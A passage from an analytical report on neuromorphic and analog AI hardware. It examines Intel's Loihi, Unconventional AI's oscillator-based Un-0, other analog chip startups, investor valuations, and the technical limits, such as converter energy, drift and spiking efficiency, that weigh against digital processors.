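That goal is taking longer to reach than it once seemed it might. In 2021 Wheeler thought Loihi's first commercial use could be as a small block inside an Intel processor, where it might replace a circuit for tasks such as removing background noise. Intel instead began putting a conventional AI accelerator in its laptop processors in 2023. This is stronger evidence against Loihi than the absence of outside buyers, because Intel had every reason to use its own neuromorphic design if it had been the better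 choice. Software was probably a large part of the decision, since a laptop has to run the networks that other companies have already written.

Intel has nonetheless kept its neuromorphic research going through several years of cuts, while dropping other products (*Intel, behind in AI chips, bets on quantum and neuromorphic processors*, Network World, 2026). In the spring it made Pushkar Ranade its chief technology officer and put him in charge of neuromorphic computing, quantum computing and other new technologies. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, told Network World that this work would not help Intel's products over the next two years. Another analyst, Ian Cutress, called Intel's neuromorphic development the best in the business, but expected anything that came of such research to work alongside today's chips rather than replace them.

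Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, wants to spend the next 10 to 15 years on a new kind of processor, possibly a neuromorphic one, with the brain's 20 watts as his benchmark (Peddie (2026), in *Intel's Tan looks past CPUs and GPUs*). Hala Point is far from that benchmark. It has about one seventy-fifth as many neurons as a human brain and can draw 130 times as much power, so each neuron may use up to 10,000 times as much. Its neurons are also far simpler than living ones.

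### Research tools and paying customers

| Program | Public money | Aim | Result | Main users | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SyNAPSE | About $53 million for IBM's project | Low-power perception and control | TrueNorth (digital) | Lawrence Livermore, Air Force Research Laboratory | No lasting product |
| OPTIMA | $78 million | Smaller, more efficient in-memory chips | None published yet | None yet | None yet |
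| SpiNNaker | UK grants and part of the Human Brain Project | Brain simulation in real time | SpiNNaker and SpiNNaker2 (digital) | More than 60 research groups | SpiNNcloud systems |
| BrainScaleS | Part of the Human Brain Project | Brain simulation faster than real time | Two generations of analog hardware | Neuroscientists, through EBRAINS | None |
| Loihi | Unclear; Intel's own project | Research leading to commercial use | Loihi 2 and Hala Point (digital) | Sandia and Intel's research community | None |

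SpiNNaker and BrainScaleS met their goals, and SpiNNaker also led to a business that its founders had not planned. SyNAPSE has a more mixed record. IBM met the target for neurons and power, but the chip seems to have had little effect on equipment in the field, which is what DARPA wanted it for. Loihi has been a productive research tool but has yet to reach the commercial part of its goal.

SpiNNcloud is the best evidence in this group that customers will pay for neuromorphic hardware. But almost all of its named customers are universities and public laboratories, which often buy a machine to study it, as Sandia did with its two systems. A laboratory can justify one large purchase even if the machine turns out to be no better than a GPU, because finding that out is part of its job. A company that runs AI for paying users would need to expect savings before buying one.

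Jülich will be able to test the machine against a leading conventional supercomputer in the same building, which should produce better evidence than the company's own figures. A commercial test may follow, because in November 2026 Sparxity signed a letter of intent with T-Systems, part of Deutsche Telekom, to bring its technology into T-Systems' data centers. Rain also had a letter of intent, for $51 million, but never received an order.

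## Why are investors still funding analog computing?

Investors are still funding analog computing mainly because AI companies are short of electricity, and a chip that used far less could be very valuable. The largest investment is in Unconventional AI, a California startup that was about two months old and had no product when it raised $475 million in December 2025 at a valuation of $4.5 billion. By comparison, Mythic has raised about $303 million in its entire history, including a large round that same month.

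### Electricity as the limit

Mythic, Syntiant and BrainChip all aimed their first chips at small devices, where saving energy meant longer battery life. The newer companies mostly want to save energy in data centers. US utilities plan to spend nearly $1.5 trillion by 2030 on infrastructure, largely because of demand from AI data centers, according to The Next Web's *Unconventional AI releases its first model, built on an oscillator architecture*. Naveen Rao, Unconventional's chief executive, expects power to become the fundamental limit on AI within a few years.

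The investors' case depends on electricity being scarce. If a data center can't get more power at any reasonable price, a chip that halves the energy per answer lets it sell up to twice as many answers. Lower electricity bills alone would not justify such large investments, because a processor that draws one kilowatt uses about 10 cents of electricity an hour, while renting it costs a few dollars an hour.

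The gain is limited by everything else that uses power. Suppose a data center draws 100 megawatts, 70 for AI calculations and 30 for cooling, networking and other equipment.

- A chip that did the calculations with a tenth of the energy would cut the total to 37 megawatts, so the site could do 2.7 times as much work.
- A chip that used a thousandth of the energy would cut it to just over 30 megawatts, so the site could do 3.3 times as much.

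Going from a tenfold saving to a thousandfold one therefore adds surprisingly little, unless the rest of the system improves too.

### Unconventional's $475 million

Unconventional wants to make AI about 1,000 times more energy-efficient by computing with coupled oscillators. Rao founded the company with Michael Carbin of MIT, Sara Achour of Stanford and MeeLan Lee, a former Google engineer.

Rao has made investors money before. He sold Nervana, a chip startup, to Intel for about $400 million in 2016, and MosaicML, an AI software company, to Databricks for $1.3 billion in 2023. The venture firms Lightspeed and Andreessen Horowitz led Unconventional's funding round, and Jeff Bezos took part. Rao invested $10 million of his own money on the same terms. DCVC and Lux Capital, which also invested in Unconventional, had helped rescue Mythic in 2023.

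Unconventional intends to sell computing as a service. Customers would send prompts over a normal network connection and get results back without handling the chips. This could avoid a problem that hurt TrueNorth, whose customers had to rework their neural networks to suit an unfamiliar chip. But Unconventional would have to do that work itself and also run data centers.

Unconventional does not appear to have announced another funding round since December 2025, though some headlines in October 2026 gave the impression that it had raised more money. The $475 million listed for the company in EconoTimes' *Etched, Unconventional AI and Legora Disclose $2.075 Billion in Funding* (2026) is from the December 2025 round.

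### How Un-0 makes an image

Unconventional released its first AI model, the image generator Un-0, on June 25, 2026. It simulates coupled oscillators on ordinary digital hardware. Unconventional AI's *Introducing Un-0* (2026) describes oscillators that pull on one another as in the Kuramoto model. Each one has its own natural speed, which is a constant added to the rate at which its phase changes.

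Suppose there are two oscillators, and one naturally runs faster by 1 radian per second. If each pulls on the other with a strength of 1, they settle into the same rhythm, with the faster one 30 degrees ahead. With a strength of 2, the gap shrinks to about 14 degrees. Changing the connections therefore changes the final pattern of phases, and with thousands of oscillators the pattern can hold enough information for a picture.

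To make a picture of, say, a volcano, Un-0 goes through these steps:

1. It gives every oscillator in a large pool a random phase.
2. It sets a smaller group of oscillators to a pattern that stands for "volcano." This group pulls on the pool, but the pool does not pull back.
3. It lets the phases evolve for a fixed time.
4. It reads the phases and passes them to a decoder, a small conventional neural network that turns them into pixels.

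The random start lets Un-0 draw many different volcanoes. During training, Unconventional adjusted the connection strengths and natural speeds until the finished pictures resembled real ones.

### Are the pictures any good?

Un-0's pictures are about as good as those of leading image generators from several years ago, and much smaller than people now expect. The usual measure of quality is the Fréchet inception distance (FID), where lower is better. An image-recognition network measures features in real and generated pictures, and the FID compares the average and spread of those features in the two sets. If there were only one feature, with an average of 3 and a standard deviation of 1 in real pictures, and an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2 in generated ones, the score would be (5 − 3)² + (2 − 1)² = 5.

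| Test | Oscillators | FID |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (32 × 32 pixels, 10 categories) | 1,024 | 11.01 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,096 | 8.76 |
| ImageNet (64 × 64 pixels) | 6,656 | 8.41 |
| ImageNet | 16,384 | 6.74 |

Live Science's *Startup's 'oscillator-based' AI technology could be 1,000 times more energy efficient* reports these results from the company. They are comparable to the original scores of Google's BigGAN (2018) and OpenAI's iDDPM (2021). Unconventional acknowledges that conventional generators still make better pictures with fewer adjustable numbers. The first version of Stable Diffusion already made pictures with 64 times as many pixels as Un-0's largest, though The Next Web went further than the company and called Un-0's results comparable to those of state-of-the-art models like Stable Diffusion.

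It is also unclear how much of the quality comes from the oscillators. *Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar model with 4,096 oscillators, which averaged 5.41 on CIFAR-10 using a slightly different version of the FID. When the team removed the oscillators and gave the decoder random numbers with a hint about the category, it still scored 10.14. Un-0, with a decoder of the same size, scored 8.86 on the same measure. The two teams trained their models differently, so the comparison is rough, but a small digital network can evidently produce much of the image quality on such an easy test.

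### From a simulation to a chip

No one has yet measured the energy that Un-0 would use on an oscillator chip, but two academic papers estimate the energy use of similar designs. One of them, *Generative Models on Analog Hardware with Dynamics* (Wang, 2026), was co-written by Unconventional's co-founder Achour. It estimates 23 microjoules per picture, about a hundredth of what digital hardware would use, while Unconventional is aiming for a thousandth. The pictures, of handwritten digits and items of clothing, were also simpler than Un-0's.

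Wang also finds that a practical chip needs sparse connections, with each oscillator wired mainly to its neighbors, and low-precision connection strengths. Un-0 connects every oscillator in its pool to every other, which for 16,384 oscillators means about 134 million pairs. Unconventional will probably have to find a version of the model that works with far fewer connections.

Un-0 would also be awkward to run on a chip, because the chip would have to change the connections between the small group and the pool every time a user asked for a different category. Sun and colleagues avoid this by keeping all the connections fixed and giving each oscillator one adjustable nudge per category. Their model also made better pictures than Un-0 at 4,096 oscillators, with a little over half as many adjustable numbers.

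They estimated the energy use by simulating circuits of a closely related design, in which voltages settle instead of phases. The analog core would use only 0.11 microjoules per picture, about 2 percent of the 5.9-microjoule total, even with the decoder on an efficient in-memory chip. With the decoder on a GPU, the total would be on the order of a thousand microjoules. That would still be much less than most conventional generators use, but nearly all of it would go to the digital part.

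An oscillator chip would not need exotic materials. Deutscher (2026), in *Unconventional AI debuts oscillator-based Un-0 model series*, points out that manufacturers already mass-produce oscillators because ordinary processors use them to keep time. An oscillator chip would also be among the chips most likely to fall under even a narrow restriction, because its parts act on one another in loops.

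### Test chips and the purchase of NeuReality

Rao told Reuters that by October 2026 Unconventional had developed its first test chip and was close to finishing a second. He had expected to need three years for research and five to develop a product, but said AI tools had sped up the work (Nellis (2026), in *Unconventional AI buys Israeli chip startup NeuReality to speed product development*). The company does not appear to have published any measurements from the chip or shown that it can run Un-0.

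Rao said the faster progress was also why the company needed engineers who had delivered finished products. On October 26, the company announced that it would buy NeuReality, an Israeli startup that designs chips and software for AI data centers. About 40 people would join, roughly doubling Unconventional's staff. The purchase fits the company's view that a thousandfold saving depends on the whole system. But NeuReality's products don't compute with oscillators, so the purchase isn't evidence that Unconventional's method works.

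Unconventional hoped to close the deal by the end of the year, according to EconoTimes' *Planned Unconventional AI Deal Would Add Israeli Team to Production Effort* (2026). As of December 5, it was not clear whether the deal had closed. The companies did not disclose the price, but Globes' *Energy efficient chip co Unconventional AI buys Israel's NeuReality* (2026) cites market estimates of $150 million to $200 million in cash and shares. Rao was on both sides of the deal, because he had invested in NeuReality in 2020 and sat on its board.

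### Capacitors, light and noise

EnCharge AI, Neurophos and Normal Computing have raised less money for quite different kinds of analog hardware.

EnCharge, a Princeton spinoff that DARPA has also funded, adds numbers with capacitors, which store electric charge. Each memory cell multiplies one bit of a weight by one bit of an input. If the result is 1, the cell charges its capacitor to, say, 1 volt, and otherwise leaves it at zero. The chip then connects the capacitors so their charge evens out. With four capacitors and three 1s, the shared voltage is 0.75 volts, which a converter reads as a sum of 3. For larger numbers, the chip repeats this for each bit and combines the results digitally.

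A capacitor's behavior depends mostly on the size and spacing of its metal parts, which factories control very precisely, and it changes little with temperature. The design therefore avoids the main problem that drove Syntiant away from analog flash. But its ordinary memory cells take up much more space than flash, so a large language model won't fit on the chip. The device still has to fetch weights from separate memory.

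EnCharge had raised more than $144 million by February 2025. That May it announced the EN100, a chip for laptops and workstations, and claimed more than 200 trillion operations per second on about 8 watts. That is roughly three times the efficiency of Mythic's M1. EnCharge does not appear to have published any sales figures.

Neurophos, a Texas company, uses light to multiply numbers. If a beam with a brightness of 4 hits an element that reflects half of it, the reflected light has a brightness of 2, the product of 4 and 0.5. A detector adds up the light from many elements. Optical components are normally far bigger than transistors, which has limited how many fit on earlier optical processors. Neurophos says its elements are 10,000 times smaller than conventional ones.

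Neurophos raised $110 million in January 2026 and expects its first chips to reach the market in 2028. It has claimed about 350 trillion operations per second per watt, nearly 40 times the figure it gives for Nvidia's B200 processor. This is a projection for an unfinished product, and by 2028 Neurophos will have to compete with digital processors newer than the B200.

Normal Computing does calculations with the random electrical noise that other designers try to suppress. Suppose a circuit pulls its voltage back toward zero with a strength of 4. Noise keeps pushing the voltage away, and in suitable units the variance of the voltage is 1/4. The circuit has in effect divided 1 by 4, and an engineer reads the answer by measuring the variance. With many connected circuits, the same method inverts a matrix, which takes a digital computer many steps. But measuring the variance to within about 1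 percent takes around 20,000 independent readings.

Normal announced the tape-out of its first chip, the CN101, in August 2025 and raised $50 million in March 2026. It also sells AI software that helps other companies design chips, so its investors are not relying on noise-based computing alone.

| Company | How it computes | Money raised | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconventional AI | Coupled oscillators | $475 million | One test chip developed, a second nearly finished |
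| EnCharge AI | Charge on capacitors | More than $144 million by February 2025 | First chip announced in 2025; no known sales figures |
| Neurophos | Light | $110 million in January 2026 | First chips expected in 2028 |
| Normal Computing | Electrical noise | $50 million in March 2026 | First chip taped out in 2025 |

### What does a $4.5 billion valuation measure?

A valuation is the price of one share multiplied by the number of shares. Unconventional had no product when it was valued at $4.5 billion, a figure based on investors paying $475 million for about a tenth of the company. Investors in startups usually receive preferred shares, which entitle them to get their money back before the founders and employees receive anything. Those shares are worth more than ordinary ones, so applying their price to the whole company overstates its value.

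The price is also compatible with a high chance of failure. Suppose investors want an average return of 20 percent a year and think Unconventional will be worth either $100 billion or nothing in seven years. Their money would have to grow about 3.6 times, so the company's expected value in seven years would have to be about $16 billion. A 16 percent chance of success would be enough. A 50 percent chance of a $32 billion company would justify the same price, so outsiders can't tell from the valuation how likely investors think success is.

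Venture funds expect most of their companies to disappoint and a few to earn enough to make up for the rest. DCVC and Lux could own part of both Mythic and Unconventional without deciding whether Mythic's flash cells or Unconventional's oscillators were the better technology.

Investors are paying partly for the team and its freedom to switch designs. Rain and Syntiant both began with analog designs and switched to digital ones, and Unconventional could do the same. A restriction on oscillator chips would therefore not wipe out the whole $4.5 billion, because the company could use its engineers and any remaining cash to build something else.

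Investors can also profit from technology that nobody ends up using. Intel dropped Nervana's chips in 2020, less than four years after buying the company, but Nervana's investors had already been paid. Returns also depend heavily on when an investor buys. NeuReality's backers valued it at $12 million in 2020 and $220 million in 2023, according to Globes. At the estimated sale price, the 2020 investors did very well and the 2023 investors probably paid too much.

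BrainChip has a chip in production, but its stock market value is about a thirtieth of Unconventional's valuation. Investors evidently care much more about how large a company might become than about what it can already sell.

Even an accurate valuation would measure the profit that shareholders expect, and society's gain could be larger or smaller. If a chip saved its customers $10 billion a year and its maker charged them $6 billion of that, the company's value would not include the $4 billion the customers kept. But some of the maker's profit might be money that Nvidia would otherwise have earned.

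## Is the technology to blame, or the business of selling AI chips?

Both the technology and the business are to blame, though not equally for every chip. Analog circuits lose much of their advantage once engineers build them into a complete device, and spiking networks often save less energy than their supporters expect. But digital AI chips have been hard to sell too. Graphcore, a British company that raised about $700 million to develop one, had revenue of $2.7 million in 2022, about half of BrainChip's that year.

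A restriction would cost very little if analog and neuromorphic chips have sold poorly because they aren't much better than digital ones. It could be expensive if they are better but lacked money, software or good timing, because those obstacles may pass.

### The energy cost of reading an analog answer

A crossbar adds up its products using almost no energy, but a converter must then turn the resulting current into a number. Converters use up to 60 percent of the energy in leading analog in-memory chips, according to *Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing* (Kavishwar and Shanbhag, 2025). *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026) uses an academic design called ISAAC as its reference point. In ISAAC, the circuits around the memory use about half the energy and a third of the area, and the converters are the largest item.

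More precise converters need much more energy. Each extra bit doubles the number of levels a converter must tell apart, so the noise must be halved. Random noise falls only with the square root of the energy used to suppress it, so when noise is the limit, one extra bit takes about four times the energy and three extra bits take about 64 times.

A designer can make the columns longer so that each conversion covers more multiplications, but a longer column has more possible sums. If the designer doubles the length and adds one bit to keep the sums distinguishable, each conversion uses four times the energy but covers only twice as many multiplications, so the converter energy per multiplication doubles.

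HERMES, an experimental IBM chip that computes in phase-change memory, is less energy-efficient when it computes more precisely. It does 9.76 trillion operations per second per watt in its faster mode and 2.48 trillion in its more precise one, according to Katti, Chaudhari and Jariwala (2026), in *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence*. They list Nvidia's H100, a digital data-center processor, between the two at 5.65 trillion.

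Engineers are finding ways to use less precise converters. Kavishwar and Shanbhag consider a column that adds 256 products, where every weight and input is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A product is 1 only if both are 1, which happens a quarter of the time, so the sum averages 64. It can range from 0 to 256 but almost always falls between about 43 and 85. A converter designed for the likely sums needs far fewer levels. In simulations, their method needed three fewer bits than earlier methods and was more accurate.

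If converters used 60 percent of a chip's energy and noise was the limit, reducing their resolution by three bits would cut the chip's total energy by a factor of about 2.4. *Investigating Energy Bounds of Analog Compute-in-Memory with Local Normalization* (2026) instead proposes rescaling values inside the memory so that a coarser converter is good enough. Converters use a lot of energy in analog chips, but the amount is still falling.

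### Weights that fade

Drift is worse in some kinds of memory than in others. In phase-change memory, a cell's conductance falls roughly in proportion to t^−ν, where t is the time since programming and ν is typically around 0.05. At that rate, a cell's conductance a month after programming is about half what it was after one second.

A chip could correct for this by scaling up all its results if every cell faded at the same rate. But if one cell has an exponent of 0.04 and another has 0.06, after a month the first keeps 55 percent of its conductance and the second keeps 41 percent. Two weights that started equal then differ by about a third, and no single correction will fix both.

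*In-Sensor-Memory Computing for Post-Von Neumann Intelligence* lists this drift and excessive variation between resistive memory cells among the main obstacles to selling fully analog designs that combine sensing, memory and computing. The paper places these designs at level 4 or 5 on the nine-level technology readiness scale, which means they have worked in a laboratory or a realistic test setting but are far from being products. Katti and colleagues also consider unreliable cells a bigger problem for chips like HERMES than the energy used by converters.

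Drift doesn't explain Mythic's weak sales, because Mythic's chips use flash memory, which holds its charge for years. EnCharge's capacitors also avoid most of the problem. Drift has mainly held back companies and laboratories that relied on newer kinds of memory.

### What the other 5 percent does to a hundredfold gain

Mythic's analog circuits handle only matrix multiplication, which Ozcelik told Harold makes up 95 percent of the work. Suppose it also uses 95 percent of the energy, and analog computing makes it 100 times more efficient but leaves the rest unchanged. A task that used 100 units of energy would then use 0.95 for the multiplication and 5 for the rest, or 5.95 in total, so the whole device would be only about 17 times more efficient.

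More generally, suppose matrix multiplication uses a share *p* of the energy. If it becomes *a* times more efficient and the rest becomes *d* times more efficient, overall efficiency improves by a factor of 1/(*p*/*a* + (1 − *p*)/*d*).

| Share of energy in matrix multiplication | Gain in multiplication | Gain in the rest | Overall gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 10 times | None | 6.9 times |
| 95% | 100 times | None | 17 times |
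| 95% | 100 times | 5 times | 51 times |
| 95% | 100 times | 100 times | 100 times |
| 80% | 100 times | None | 4.8 times |
| 80% | 100 times | 5 times | 21 times |

If the other 5 percent stays unchanged, the overall gain can't exceed a factor of 20, however good the analog part becomes. Improving the digital part makes a big difference, so it made sense for Mythic to buy Videantis. But to be 100 times more efficient overall, Mythic would have to improve the digital part a hundredfold as well, and it's hard to see how it could.

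The calculation assumes that each part of a system uses energy in proportion to the work it does, which is often wrong. In a system that *SMART-AIMC* (2026) analyzes, the in-memory circuits do 829 billion operations, or 92 percent of the total, and the other circuits do 69 billion. Yet the in-memory circuits use less than half of the energy at every converter precision tested. Even if they used none, the system's energy use would fall by less than half.

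A digital competitor can improve as well. Suppose it makes the other 5 percent five times more efficient, as Mythic does, and makes matrix multiplication ten times more efficient by keeping weights close to the arithmetic circuits. It then uses 9.5 + 1 = 10.5 units of energy, while the analog device uses 0.95 + 1 = 1.95. The analog device is still more efficient, but only by a factor of about 5.

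### Do spikes save energy?

A spiking network saves energy only if its neurons fire rarely enough. *Reconsidering the Energy Efficiency of Spiking Neural Networks Inference from Analytical Perspectives* (Yan, Bai and colleagues, 2024) compares spiking networks with conventional networks that have the same structure and weights.

In these spiking networks, a neuron represents a number by how often it fires over a series of time steps. With five steps, it can fire between zero and five times, which gives six possible values. A neuron in the equivalent conventional network sends the same value once, as a 3-bit number.

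When a neuron fires several times, the chip may have to read the same weight several times. Suppose 80 percent of the values in the conventional network are zero and the chip skips them, so it reads a weight for only 20 percent of its inputs. If each input in the spiking version fires in 10 percent of the time steps, it sends an average of 0.5 spikes over five steps. The spiking network therefore reads weights 2.5 times as often.

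The spiking network makes up for some of this because it only adds, while the conventional network also multiplies. Yan and colleagues calculate that, under typical conditions for neuromorphic hardware, a spiking network with five time steps uses less energy than the conventional one if its inputs fire less than 5.7 percent of the time. When they ran a standard image-recognition network on small pictures, the rate was 7.1 percent, and they estimated that the spiking version would use 1.4 times as much energy as the conventional one. With three time steps, the two used about the same energy, but the accuracy of both fell from 92 percent to 82 percent.

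These are calculations, not measurements on chips, and other comparisons reach different results:

- *STEP* (2025) finds that a spiking version of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, needs slightly less energy for arithmetic than a conventional low-precision version. It needs more in total once memory access is included.
- *Sustainable AI* (2025) finds that conventional networks usually win on well-optimized digital hardware, unless the spiking network fires very little and needs very few time steps.
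- *Spike-Aware Gradient-Based Mixed-Precision Quantization of Spiking Neural Networks for Vision Applications* (2026) simulates two digital accelerators built around the same arithmetic unit. The spiking one uses 2.6 to 4.5 times less energy, and does best with few time steps.
- *Memristor-Based Spiking Neural Network Accelerator for Bio-inspired Interception Task* (2026) estimates that an analog spiking circuit would use 12.7 times less energy than a digital one. But the network has only 30 hidden neurons, and the estimate covers the response to a single spike.

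The last result suggests that spikes and analog circuits may work well together. A spiking neuron only has to detect whether its total has passed a threshold, so it doesn't need a precise converter. Small sensors may benefit most from this, as Innatera hopes. But even the most favorable of these estimates is far below a hundredfold saving.

BrainChip's Akida largely avoids repeated reads because it sends each nonzero value only once. In this respect it works more like the conventional twin than the spiking one.

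### Training and software

Spiking networks are also harder to train. Training works by making small changes to the weights and keeping the ones that reduce the error. If a neuron has a threshold of 10 and its total input rises from 7 to 7.1, it still doesn't fire. The error stays the same, so the training program can't detect that the change was in the right direction.

The usual solution is to treat the neuron during training as if it responds gradually, then use real spikes when the network runs. Researchers disagree about how well this has solved the problem. Katti and colleagues write that spiking networks remain difficult to train and program. Muir and Sheik (2025), in *The road to commercial success for neuromorphic technologies*, consider the method an off-the-shelf technique supported by good open-source tools. They are from SynSense, which sells spiking chips, so they know the practical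 side well but also have a reason to be optimistic.

Muir and Sheik think the two main problems left are how to program neuromorphic chips for general use and how to deploy them at scale. They also think newer neuromorphic chips have become easier to deploy by moving from analog to digital circuits. If they are right, most of the remaining obstacles for spiking chips are commercial, and the field has been avoiding the difficulties of analog circuits by switching to digital ones.

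Missing software is both a technical problem and a business one. A chip company needs good software to attract customers, but it needs revenue or patient investors to pay for developing it. Nvidia has spent almost two decades on its programming tools, and most AI researchers learned to do their work with them. Any new chip, analog or digital, has to compete with that.

New kinds of network can also arrive before a chip is ready. *A Review of Neuroscience-Inspired Machine Learning* (2024) points out that network designs change faster than hardware. Analog chips that handle only one kind of operation well are especially vulnerable to these changes, though matrix multiplication has stayed important through every recent one.

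### Models that don't fit

A chip that never moves its weights must have room for all of them, and today's largest models are far too big for any single chip. This limits analog in-memory computing, but many digital chip companies face the same problem. Groq's digital chip, for example, has 230 megabytes of memory, so a language model with 70 billion 8-bit weights would need at least 305 of these chips.

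Groq connects hundreds of chips. Cerebras, another American company, makes each processor from an entire silicon wafer, the disc that factories normally cut into many chips. Each wafer has 44 gigabytes of memory next to the arithmetic circuits, so a model of the same size would need two.

Limited memory capacity has so far kept analog chips from being used for large language models, but the experience of Groq and Cerebras suggests that a company with enough money can work around this limit. Mythic's flash cells have an advantage in capacity, because they store a weight in far less space than ordinary on-chip memory.

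### Digital chips keep improving

A new chip has to compete with the digital processors on sale when it is released, not those on sale when its design began. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, can do up to 3.1 trillion 8-bit operations per second per watt. The H100, released in 2022, can do 5.65 trillion, about 1.8 times as many. If digital chips kept improving at that pace, a tenfold efficiency advantage would shrink to less than twofold in six years, and Mythic's second chip is due six years after its first.

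Digital designs can also use the newest factories. *From RISC-V Cores to Neuromorphic Arrays* (2025) gives this as a reason why digital neuromorphic chips can be more complex and precise than analog ones. Katti and colleagues' figures for several chips allow a rough comparison of digital and analog designs. In the table, a smaller number of nanometers generally means a newer manufacturing process.

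| Chip | Circuits | Process | Trillion operations per second per watt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loihi 2 | Digital | 7 nm | 15 |
| HERMES, faster mode | Analog and digital | 14 nm | 9.76 |
| SpiNNaker2 | Digital | 22 nm | 6.4 |
| Nvidia H100 | Digital | 5 nm | 5.65 |
| HERMES, precise mode | Analog and digital | 14 nm | 2.48 |
| BrainScaleS-2 | Analog and digital | 65 nm | 0.009 |

These are peak figures from different tasks, so small differences mean little. The H100's figure assumes that half the weights are zero, but its power use also includes 80 gigabytes of main memory, which the research chips don't have. BrainScaleS-2 imitates living neurons in detail, so its low figure is weak evidence about analog AI. Still, the comparison makes it look very unlikely that existing analog chips have a hundredfold advantage.

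Tobi Delbruck, who leads a research group on neuromorphic sensors at ETH Zurich, has come to a similar view. In *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026), he writes that "slavishly imitating the brain was holding us back" while digital chips continued to improve. He still sees a use for analog circuits close to sensors, and he expects mass-produced phones, wearables and robots to adopt the neuromorphic idea of skipping unnecessary work.

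Digital chips may not keep improving at their past rate. Katti and colleagues note that the energy efficiency of computing historically doubled about every 1.57 years, but that the trend is flattening as chips approach a floor of about 100 femtojoules per operation. The H100 already uses only about 177. Chips may be able to go below that floor, since Loihi 2's figure works out to 67 femtojoules, although it was helped by a network in which most values were zero. If digital chips stop improving, analog companies will have more time to catch up, and any advantage they gain will last longer.

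### What happened to digital AI-chip startups?

Digital startups have had very mixed results, even though they didn't have to deal with converters or drift.

| Company | Money raised | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Graphcore | About $700 million | Sold to SoftBank in 2024, reportedly for about $600 million |
| Untether AI | More than $150 million | Closed in June 2025 |
| Groq | About $1.8 billion | Licensed its technology to Nvidia in a deal reported at $20 billion |
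| Cerebras | About $2.8 billion, then $5.5 billion from its stock market listing | Listed in May 2026; not yet profitable |
| Taalas | About $219 million | Bought by AMD in August 2026 |
| Etched | Close to $1 billion by January 2026 | Independent; no known sales figures |
| MatX | More than $500 million in its February 2026 round | Independent; no known sales figures |

Untether AI, based in Toronto, is the clearest case of a company that failed despite good technology. Its digital chips kept memory next to the arithmetic circuits. In 2024 they achieved some of the best energy-efficiency results for image recognition in MLPerf, an industry benchmark whose results competitors can review. Less than a year later the company closed, and AMD hired many of its engineers. Energy efficiency was also the main selling point of Mythic and BrainChip.

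Graphcore had a working product and far more money than any analog company of its time. At its peak, investors valued it at about $2.8 billion. But its sales never came close to justifying that valuation, and SoftBank reportedly bought it for less than investors had put in.

Groq nearly failed too. Forbes reported in 2024 that the company had lost $88 million the year before, on revenue as low as $3.4 million. Customers became interested after Groq showed that its chips could run language models unusually fast. In December 2025 Nvidia agreed to license Groq's technology and hired its founder, Jonathan Ross, and other senior staff. If Groq had run out of money in 2023, its record would have looked much like Mythic's.

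Cerebras has been the biggest success. Its shares were offered at $185 and closed their first day at $311.07, which valued the company at $67 billion (Bloomberg Law, *AI Chipmaker Cerebras Climbs 68% After Year’s Biggest IPO*, 2026). By mid-November they had fallen to about $109 (InTickers, *Cerebras Systems Inc. (CBRS) Stock Analysis*), 41 percent below the offer price. The company was still worth roughly $23 billion if its number of shares had not changed much.

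Cerebras's adjusted revenue was $230.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, 70 percent more than a year earlier, according to *Surging AI chip revenue and Microsoft deal boost Cerebras Systems stock* (Wheatley, 2026). It also had $26 billion in unfilled orders, much of it from OpenAI. OpenAI's interest helped Cerebras far more than it helped Rain, because Cerebras had a finished product to sell.

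Cerebras and Groq both moved from selling chips toward selling access to them over the internet. Cerebras's hardware sales fell to $68.9 million in the third quarter from $96.8 million a year earlier, while revenue from cloud and other services more than tripled to $141.9 million (24/7 Wall St.'s *Cerebras Systems CBRS Q3 2026* (2026)). Customers who buy access this way don't have to program an unfamiliar chip, which is also true of Unconventional's planned service.

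The three younger companies are harder to judge. Taalas builds a model's weights permanently into the wiring of a digital chip, so the chip doesn't have to fetch them. This is another way to get the benefit promised by analog in-memory computing, and AMD evidently thought it was worth buying. Etched designs chips specifically for transformers. MatX, founded by two former Google chip specialists, reached a valuation of several billion dollars, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Chip Startup MatX Raises $500 Million to Compete With Nvidia* (2026). Like Unconventional's investors, those behind Etched and MatX are betting on future sales.

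### Did digital companies fail less often?

Digital startups don't seem to have failed less often. The difference is that a few of them succeeded on a very large scale.

The fairest comparison is between companies that started around the same time. The digital chip companies Graphcore, Untether, Groq and Cerebras were all founded by 2018, as were Mythic, Rain, Aspinity and Innatera, which began with analog designs. Of the four digital companies, one closed, one sold at a loss and two became extremely valuable. None of the analog companies became very valuable. Rain collapsed, Mythic ran out of money and recovered, Innatera is selling its first chips, and Aspinity's current position is unclear.

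Both successes were digital chip companies, but that could easily be chance. Two companies picked at random from these eight would both be digital 21 percent of the time.

The comparison also favors digital companies because Groq and Cerebras are famous for having succeeded. *AI processor start-ups, the money continues to flow in* (Peddie) counts more than 100 private companies developing AI processors, with $28 billion invested in total. Suppose one in 20 such companies becomes a big success, and analog companies have the same chance as digital ones. Four analog companies would then have an 81 percent chance of producing no big success. That chance would fall below 5 percent only with at least 59 analog companies.

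A difference in funding makes the comparison even less informative. The four digital companies raised more than $5 billion from private investors, over ten times as much as the four analog ones. That money paid for software, repeated chip designs and years of waiting. Investors may have given them more because their technology was more promising, but the extra money would have helped them in any case.

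The companies also sold to different customers. Groq and Cerebras succeeded in data centers during the boom in language models, when buyers would pay a lot for faster answers. The analog companies mostly aimed at small devices, where a chip may cost only a few dollars. Digital companies such as Syntiant and GrAI Matter Labs have struggled there too, so the analog companies' poor record may be partly due to the low value of this market rather than to their technology.

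Engineers' decisions are better evidence of a technical problem than company outcomes. Syntiant and Rain switched from analog to digital, and *From RISC-V Cores to Neuromorphic Arrays* describes another neuromorphic startup that began with analog processors and now also offers digital ones. These companies had a strong incentive to make their original technology work. No well-known AI-chip startup appears to have moved from digital to analog. Three cases are not many, but they are harder to explain by a lack of customers, because Syntiant switched before it had a mass-market product.

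### What each explanation means for a restriction

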